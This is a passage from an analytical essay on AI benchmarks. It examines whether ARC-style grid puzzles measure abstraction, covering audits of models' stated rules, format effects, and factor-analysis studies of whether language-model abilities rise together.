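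Evolution couldn't prepare anyone for coloured grids, whereas a developer can train a model on thousands of them, and this is one objection to treating evolution as pretraining. The difference is real but smaller than it seems, because the designers built the puzzles around concepts that come naturally to people. Whatever evolution did supply is therefore likely to be useful.

Byrnes points out that a short idea can take a very long time to find, so evolution's long search isn't evidence against the view that intelligence is a compact capacity.

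### One comparison, several bills

Suppose a system with no training solves a new puzzle from three examples by trying 100 million rules. Suppose a second system, trained on 100,000 puzzles, needs six examples but tries only 1,000 rules.

| What the evaluator charges for | Searcher | Practised system | More efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the new puzzle | 3 | 6 | Searcher |
| Rules tried on the new puzzle | 100 million | 1,000 | Practised system |
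| All puzzles seen, including training | 1 | 100,001 | Searcher |

When training is included, the ranking depends on how many puzzles the systems go on to solve. If training the practised system took as much computation as trying a trillion rules, the searcher uses far less computation in total for a single puzzle. The totals are equal after about 10,000 puzzles, and after a million the practised system has used only about 1% as much as the searcher.

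The searcher's lead on lifetime data also depends on leaving out whatever its designer learned from other puzzles.

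## Audits of the tests: do they measure abstraction?

Chollet designed ARC to test abstraction, or finding a general rule behind a few cases. The cost of solving an ARC puzzle matters only if solving it requires abstraction. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities that nobody can measure directly, such as personality.

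An auditor can check whether a solver reached its answer by the method the designers intended or by a shortcut. She can also change something that shouldn't matter, such as how the colours are written, and see whether the score changes. She can check whether the score predicts anything else, and whether the items cover the whole ability or only part of it.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Most defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. A benchmark can therefore have "reasoning" in its name without good evidence that its items measure reasoning.

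ARC does better than most tests, since it has a detailed definition behind it, original puzzles and a good deal of human testing. Its current name, ARC-AGI, is less apt, because it refers to artificial general intelligence and the test is a set of grid puzzles. According to Chollet and colleagues, the name was changed from ARC to avoid confusion with other benchmarks.

### One concept, many puzzles

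A right answer to one counting puzzle is weak evidence that the solver can count, because some other rule may produce the same grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) therefore tests each of 16 concepts with ten easy puzzles, each with three test grids. For sameness, the solver has to keep only the shapes that match in one puzzle, keep lines that run in the same direction in another, and compare the two halves of a grid in a third. A shortcut might work on one of these puzzles but probably not on all of them.

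With three tries per grid, people averaged between 83% and 97%, depending on the concept. GPT-4 scored between 3% and 33%, and the winner of the 2020 ARC competition scored between 23% and 77%. The researchers excluded 67 of their 482 participants for failing very easy puzzles or giving nonsensical explanations. This was sensible, but it raises the human average.

Varying a concept makes lucky shortcuts less likely, but a program can still do fairly well if its author wrote suitable operations. The 2020 winner solved about half of the test grids by combining 142 hand-written grid operations.

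A larger version, *ConceptARC at Scale*, appeared in November 2026 with 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids. The best open model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

The second figure is less damning than it looks because it combines misunderstanding with errors in execution. A model that always had the right rule but drew each grid correctly only 90% of the time would get all ten grids right in 35% of puzzles.

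The pretrained models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC and 31% on the new puzzles. The originals have been public since 2023, so familiarity may explain part of the difference. The new puzzles may also be harder in ways that have little to do with the concepts. The original counting puzzles, for example, usually show the answer as a separate bar, while the new ones paint it over the input grid. Qwen3.5-27B scored only 33% on the new counting puzzles.

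The same researchers looked for abstractions inside the models by comparing their internal activity after they had read each puzzle's examples. In 73% of comparisons, Qwen3.5-27B's activity was more similar for two puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, than for two that required different operations. When the puzzles were grouped by the designers' 16 concepts instead, the figure was 65%. Chance is 50% in both cases. The model evidently represents something general about the puzzles, though this matches the designers' concepts less well than it matches the operations. It is unknown whether the model uses this representation when it solves a puzzle.

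### Right answers from unintended rules

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the 480 ConceptARC test grids and asked for the rule in words as well as the output grid. They then judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong.

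In one puzzle, the input is a row of coloured cells and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them by number and return the second smallest. This rule fitted every example and gave the right answer, but it relies on the arbitrary digits that stand for colours. In another puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by colour number and remove the first two. This rule also fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

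About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is uncertain because 19% of the rules behind people's correct grids were missing or too unclear to judge. If those grids are excluded, the human figure rises to 9%.

The table gives results for models that had a medium reasoning budget and could run Python code. The share of intended rules covers all answers, right or wrong.

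| Solver | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Images: correct grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 57% | 29% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 57% | 7% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 46% | 6% | 24% |
| People, first try | – | – | 73% | At least 54% |

With text, o3 produced the correct grid more often than Claude, by about 20 percentage points, but the two found the intended rule equally often. With images, all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. Grid accuracy alone therefore overstated o3's ability to abstract with text and understated all three models' ability with images.

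The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because people saw coloured pictures and had no digits to exploit. Nobody has tested whether they would use similar tricks if they worked from text. A stated rule may also differ from whatever produced the grid, although the two agreed in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined. Models also don't always solve a puzzle the same way. When the researchers ran a sample of 48 test grids three times, each model gave the same type of rule every time on only about 55% of them.

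Several rules can fit the same few examples, so using an unintended rule isn't necessarily bad reasoning. People's explanations more often mentioned objects and shapes, while the models' more often mentioned cells, rows and numbers. In Chollet's terms, the models had different priors from people, and the test is fair only if those taking it share the same priors.

The models also reused certain techniques, such as drawing a box around a shape or following connected cells to the edge of the grid, for unrelated concepts. These resemble the stock of reusable methods in the accumulated-skill view. But people's habit of looking for objects could be part of a similar stock, so the difference between the two sets of rules doesn't show that people have a compact ability the models lack.

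### What the 2026 models can do with a rule

Those three models date from 2025. The *PotARCin* tests, which require a model to use a puzzle's rule in five different ways, covered newer models. On the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the right output grid 84% to 89% of the time, but they passed all five tests on far fewer puzzles. Beger and colleagues take the gap as a sign that models can solve a puzzle without fully acquiring the skill.

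Their control experiment suggests that much of the gap is due to unreliability. They retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed all five tests. Giving each of the five tests once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% when a single test was given five times. Asking for different uses of the rule therefore added only about five percentage points.

They also found that models often wrote a correct program for a rule and then gave answers on other tests that contradicted it. But a wrong answer will nearly always contradict a correct program. Each test also began in a fresh conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again and may have reached a different one.

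The tests show a difference between models that ordinary scores miss. Kimi K2.5 produced correct grids 63% of the time, compared with 73% for MiniMax M2.5, but it passed all five tests on 39% of puzzles, compared with 21% for MiniMax. There is no human comparison, however, and people who can solve a puzzle may also make mistakes when they have to repair a faulty example or work backwards from an output.

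None of these audits covers the models that scored above 95% on ARC-AGI-2 later in 2026. Those models may well state the intended rules more often, but their scores can't establish that.

### Digits, symbols and pictures

If a model has found a puzzle's rule, it shouldn't matter whether red appears as "2" or "&". Beger and colleagues replaced each digit in the public evaluation puzzles with a symbol and gave both versions to GPT-5.2. Its average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

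They suspect that the model had trained on ARC puzzles in their usual form. Or it may handle digits better in general, since arrays of numbers are far more common in computer code than arrays of punctuation marks. Either way, an arbitrary choice by the designers added about 14 points to the model's score on ARC-AGI-1. But the model kept most of its score, so tricks with digits can't explain most of its success.

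Presenting the puzzles as images made a much larger difference. At a medium reasoning setting and without tools, o3 scored 77% on ConceptARC when the puzzles were given as text and 6% when they were given as images. With images, it often got the grid size wrong, and running image-processing code helped. In *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (2025), GPT-4o also did best on 100 ARC puzzles when it received only text.

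Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate seeing from reasoning in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*. A model first described each picture in words without seeing the others, so the description couldn't give away the rule. It then tried to solve the puzzle with the help of the descriptions. On Mini-ARC, which uses five-by-five grids, this raised GPT-4o's score from 8% to 20%. In another test, about which objects switch on a light, the weaker model LLaVA-1.5 went from 22% to 82.5% when GPT-4o wrote the descriptions, not far below the 93% that GPT-4o scored alone.

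The researchers also read the models' explanations and attributed roughly 80% of the failures to perception. That figure probably overstates how much perception alone held the models back. They assigned each failure to the first step that went wrong, and perception comes first, so if a model misread a grid and would also have missed the rule, they counted only the perceptual failure. Even with descriptions, GPT-4o failed 80% of Mini-ARC. Perception and reasoning are also hard to separate in these puzzles, because deciding which cells form one object can be a large part of solving them.

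ARC Prize's standard tests use text, but this creates its own problem because a grid written row by row puts each cell as far from the one below it as the grid is wide. In *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025), models had to find an X in a grid and say which quarter it was in. They did well on small grids, but on the largest the OpenAI models scored only 20% to 30%, about the same as guessing. Most errors came from misreading the X's position. Those grids were up to 300 cells wide, ten times ARC's limit, so the effect on ARC is surely smaller.

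LeGris and colleagues found that people's success was only weakly correlated with the size of the output grid on the training puzzles (−0.16), and hardly at all on the evaluation puzzles. In ConceptARC, o3 scored 80% on counting puzzles, which often have tiny answers, while people scored 61%. On puzzles that require removing stray cells and reproducing everything else, o3 scored 47% and people 89%. Some of o3's apparent difficulty with concepts may be difficulty copying large grids.

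Building knowledge of two-dimensional space into a network can raise its ARC score considerably. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) treats each puzzle as turning one image into another. Its network, VARC, starts from random weights. The first version read the grid as a single line of cells and scored about 27% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. Better information about each cell's row and column raised the score to 43%. Reading small patches instead of single cells, and training on shifted and enlarged copies of the grids, raised it to 54.5%.

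The score doubled with no change to the puzzles and no language training. In Chollet's formula these additions are priors, and people have them too. A text model that lacks them has to compensate, so comparing its score with a person's partly measures that handicap. But VARC's network scored just 8% on ARC-AGI-2, where rules interact, so its result doesn't show that ARC is only about vision.

### A narrow sample of learning

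Even an ARC puzzle free of these problems tests a particular kind of learning. The solver gets all the evidence at once, the evidence contains no errors, one fixed rule explains it, and the answer is either exactly right or wrong. The solver also never has to remember anything from one puzzle to the next. Someone learning to cook or to manage a team, by contrast, has to decide what to try, gets feedback that is late and partly misleading, and improves over months.

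Bean and colleagues recommend defining the full range of tasks a benchmark is meant to cover, then sampling from it. Chollet's formula requires something similar because it averages over every task in a chosen scope. But ARC's puzzles are limited to those its designers could think of and fit in a grid, so a score on them can't be treated as an average over everything people learn.

The designers accept part of this criticism. They built ARC-AGI-3 to also test whether a system can explore, choose a goal and carry out a plan, though its games still have fixed rules.

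### The designers' replies

ARC Prize guards against memorized answers mainly by keeping its test puzzles hidden. This largely rules out memorization, the crudest explanation of a high score. It doesn't prevent models from using unintended rules or stop the format from affecting their scores, because hidden puzzles are written in the same digits as public ones.

Developers can train on lookalike puzzles, so ARC Prize concludes in *ARC-AGI-3* that private tests must also differ substantially from anything their designers publish. It says the games are meant to test reasoning rather than perception, which is one reason they are turn-based.

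ARC Prize's most ambitious reply is that ARC scores had predictive value. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 barely moved until OpenAI's first reasoning models, and ARC Prize calls the test the only benchmark at the time that precisely identified their arrival. The organization also says that progress on ARC-AGI-2 then tracked the rise of useful coding agents.

The first part is fairly good evidence that the test is valid. If it measured only accumulated knowledge, scores should have risen steadily as models were trained on more text. Instead, they rose after a change in how models worked, roughly the kind Chollet had said was missing.

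But it is one event, and ARC Prize described its significance afterwards. Showing that only ARC picked it out would require comparing ARC with other difficult tests from the same months. The claim about coding is weaker still. Almost everything about AI improved during 2025, so ARC scores and coding ability would have risen together whether or not they were related. And if leading models had trained heavily on similar puzzles by then, as ARC Prize suspects, the rise on ARC-AGI-2 may partly reflect how much developers spent on that training, just as progress in coding partly reflected spending on training for coding.

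### What a score can support

A high score on hidden puzzles is evidence that a system can produce correct answers to new puzzles of this kind, given the same format and computation. It doesn't show that the system used the concept the designer intended, or that it learned efficiently, since efficiency depends on priors that nobody has measured. The case for abstraction is much stronger if the score stays high when the symbols are changed and each rule is tested on several more grids, and if the system states the intended rules.

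A low score shows only that the system failed under the test conditions. Claude Sonnet 4 drew the right grid for 7% of picture puzzles but found the intended rule twice as often, so its score understated its ability to find rules. Before attributing a low score to a lack of abstraction, an evaluator has to check that the system could read the input, retain it and write out an answer of the required size.

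Comparing two scores from one system can remove some of these doubts. The released o3 was given both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 as digits in text. It solved about half of the first but almost none of the second, so an inability to read such grids can't explain the second result. ARC Prize's explanation, that o3 couldn't handle several interacting rules, is plausible, but the ARC-AGI-2 grids were also larger. Finding out how much of the drop was due to size would require testing o3 on small grids with interacting rules or large grids with a single rule.

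## Statistical studies: do abilities rise together?

If fast learning depends on one general ability, as the compact-capacity view holds, a model that beats others on one kind of test should tend to beat them on the rest. Since 2023, researchers have checked this by comparing many language models on many tests. The scores mostly rise together, often more closely than people's do, but a general ability is only one of several possible explanations.

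### From correlations to factors

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It is 1 if they rise together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on different mental tests all correlate positively. He proposed that a single general factor, g, contributes to scores on every test.

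Factor analysis works backwards from the correlations to a few unseen quantities that could have produced them. In the simplest version, each score has two parts:

score on test i = λᵢ · g + eᵢ

Here g is the person's level on the general factor, λᵢ (lambda) is the test's loading, or how strongly it depends on g, and eᵢ is everything particular to that test. If every score has a variance of 1, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. An arithmetic test with a loading of 0.8 and a vocabulary test with a loading of 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. The general factor accounts for 64% of the variation in arithmetic (0.8 squared) and 49% of the variation in vocabulary. The analyst starts with the correlations and looks for loadings that reproduce them. If one factor can't reproduce the correlations, she adds another.

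Some studies instead use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. This gives higher percentages, because the first component also includes some of the variation specific to each test. Even with five unrelated tests, the first component would capture at least 20% of the variation.

A strong factor may or may not cause the scores it summarises. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, compare thermometers with economic indexes. Several cheap thermometers agree because the same temperature determines their readings. An economic index also summarises figures that move together, but it doesn't cause any of them.

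### Studies of language models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues found that three factors fitted their data better than one. They called these reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next word). Models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling, which is hard to explain with a single ability. However, the study covered only 29 models, and the three factors fitted the data rather poorly.

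Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, had a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and dropped all but 591, because many were near copies. They found a strong general factor, and scores on their 12 tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, also found that one component captured most of the variation in scores.

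Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a smaller second component, which it calls "Claudiness". Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

Two of the 2026 studies, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh's *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, again found one dominant dimension.

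| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, 82% together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor, 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | First component, nearly 80%; first three, 97% |
| Epoch AI | Not stated | Up to 39 | First component, about half |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component, 90% |

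The number of factors depends partly on the analyst's choices. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) finds that one factor accounts for almost 70% of the variation, but keeps three for its predictions. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026), which analyses 5,055 models' answers to 858 individual questions, also uses three: quantitative reasoning, commonsense, and resistance to common misconceptions. The number also depends on which tests are included. *ADELE technical blog* points out that psychologists needed decades to assemble tests covering most aspects of human intelligence, and that AI may need a different set.

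Krakauer argues that the general factor is now weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component captured 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. He acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a trend. He also removed the first component from the five-benchmark data and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of underlying specialised abilities. But the five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in that component, so removing it forces each model's remaining scores to add up to about zero, which alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25.

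A more basic limitation is that nearly all these tests measure skill. Ilić and Gignac had no good test of fluid reasoning, and they leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or only achievement. To find a general factor for skill-acquisition efficiency in Chollet's sense, researchers would have to measure how much models improve on many unfamiliar tasks when given the same experience.

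### Thomson's hundred skills

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson realised in 1914 that positive correlations between tests don't require a general factor, as Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) recount in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. In his model, the mind has many small, independent elements, and each test draws on a random sample of them.

Suppose there are 100 independent skills, so that knowing how good someone is at one tells you nothing about the other 99. Each skill varies between people with a variance of 1. A test uses 50 skills chosen at random, and the score is their sum, so its variance is 50. A second test also uses 50. Each of these has a one-in-two chance of being in the first test, so the tests share 25 skills on average. Only the shared skills make the scores vary together, which gives a covariance of 25:

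expected correlation = 25 / √(50 × 50) = 0.5

The overlap will usually be between 20 and 30 skills, so most correlations will be between 0.4 and 0.6. That is about the level found in people, although the skills here are unrelated to one another. Factor analysis of a dozen such tests would find one general factor that accounts for about half the variation.

More generally, if each test uses a share p of the skills, the expected correlation is p. The average correlation of 0.73 among language models would require each test to use 73% of the skills. That could be true of these benchmarks, since nearly all of them involve reading English, understanding the question and answering in the right format.

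According to *Measuring mental capacity*, Thomson's model and Spearman's are statistically indistinguishable, though they describe very different brains. Raising Spearman's g would improve every test score, whereas improving one of Thomson's 100 skills would slightly improve about half of the scores. Hanson's view that progress comes from many modest advances fits Thomson's model better.

Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected to the sampling model because some very narrow tests depend heavily on g, while closely related tests, such as repeating digits forwards and backwards, may correlate only modestly. Brain damage can also impair one specific ability. Van der Maas and colleagues, who report these objections, aren't sure that the findings are robust.

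Tredoux (2025) objects that Thomson's model is purely illustrative and restates Spearman's idea from a different starting point. He has a point, because the example contains a general quantity. A person's total across all 100 skills would correlate with every test at about 0.71. But this total measures how large a stock of skills the person has, and it would exist even if nobody had a general ability to learn.

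### Skills that help each other

In 2006 van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because each helps the others grow. They borrowed the mathematics from ecology:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

The level of ability i is xᵢ, aᵢ is its growth rate, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone, which depends on genes and environment. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. The first term describes growth that slows as the ability nears its limit, and the second adds the help from other abilities. When growth stops, the equation reduces to:

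xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

If vocabulary and reasoning have M = 0.3 in both directions and both limits are 10, both abilities end at 14.3. If the limit for vocabulary is 20, vocabulary reaches 25.3 and reasoning rises to 17.6, although the limit for reasoning hasn't changed. In a population where the two limits are unrelated and vary equally, the final abilities correlate at 0.55.

If every ability helps every other equally, the model produces exactly the same pattern of correlations as a single factor with equal loadings. Following people over time can separate the two explanations. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and better reasoners gained more vocabulary. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic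 Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same in 227 children aged six to eight.

This is fairly good evidence that mutualism contributes to the correlations between abilities in people. Mutualism is also close to the accumulated-skill view. The model requires only weak links between abilities, so it can explain the correlations even when transfer between distant subjects is poor.

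### More of everything

A language model can score well on everything simply because it had more training on every subject, as larger models usually do. Similarly, among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words.

The data are consistent with this explanation. Ruan and colleagues found that, within a family of models, the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training computation. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used data from over 4,000 models to separate a general factor from factors specific to six benchmarks. The general factor rose strongly and consistently with the number of weights, while most of the specific factors barely changed. The main exception was knowledge, which improved with size more than the general factor predicted.

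Release dates have a similar effect. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories, such as coding and mathematics. But it warns that comparing models released years apart inflates these figures, because a 2025 model will beat a 2019 model at almost anything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. Some of the remaining common variation may reflect differences in size and budget, which can be large even among models released in the same month.

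Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, developers can only improve a single underlying ability, which helps with everything. In the "contingent" one, they work on each ability separately, but the scores still rise together because customers want all of them. Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

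Experiments could reveal more than further correlational studies would. If a developer trains a model on one subject and its scores on unrelated subjects improve, something general has improved. Nguyen and Trinh's network improved greatly at synthetic grid puzzles without improving at ARC, but this is only one result, from a small network.

### Grids and games

The ARC tests may measure something that the general factor mostly doesn't capture. In a study by Haznitrama and colleagues, models' scores on picture puzzles of the kind used to test fluid intelligence correlated at 0.87 with their ARC-AGI-2 scores, but at 0.09 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks. The 0.87 correlation is based on six models, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to nearly 1.

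Scores can diverge even between the two ARC tests. Inkling 2 Small and GPT-5.6 both did far better on the grids of ARC-AGI-2 than on the games of ARC-AGI-3. But ARC Prize's results page mixes scores from different harnesses without labelling them. For example, GPT-5.6's score on the games comes from the standard harness, while GPT-6.2's comes from the provider adapter. To make the comparison fairer, this table uses only standard-harness scores for the games, from ARC Prize and Faisal.

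| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 81.2% |
| GPT-6 | 95.0% | 62.7% |
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 70.3% |

These models score within six points of each other on the grids but 73 points apart on the games. It is unclear which harness was used for Inkling 2 Small's 2.55%. OpenAI's two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6's score on the public games. If Inkling 2 Small was run on the standard harness and retained reasoning tripled its score, it would still reach only about 8%.

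The games' scoring exaggerates the split by making weak results look much more extreme than they are. In the earlier example of a five-level game, a player that solved 42% of the levels it reached would score about 7.8%, and one that solved 23% would score about 2.5%.

Across all 19 models for which ARC Prize lists both scores, the rank correlation between the two tests is still about 0.89, though the mixed harnesses may affect it. A factor analyst could reasonably count that as support for a general factor. But the 11 models that scored above 80% on the grids scored anywhere from 2.55% to 100% on the games, so a high score on one test can be a poor guide to a model's score on the other even when both rank models in nearly the same order.
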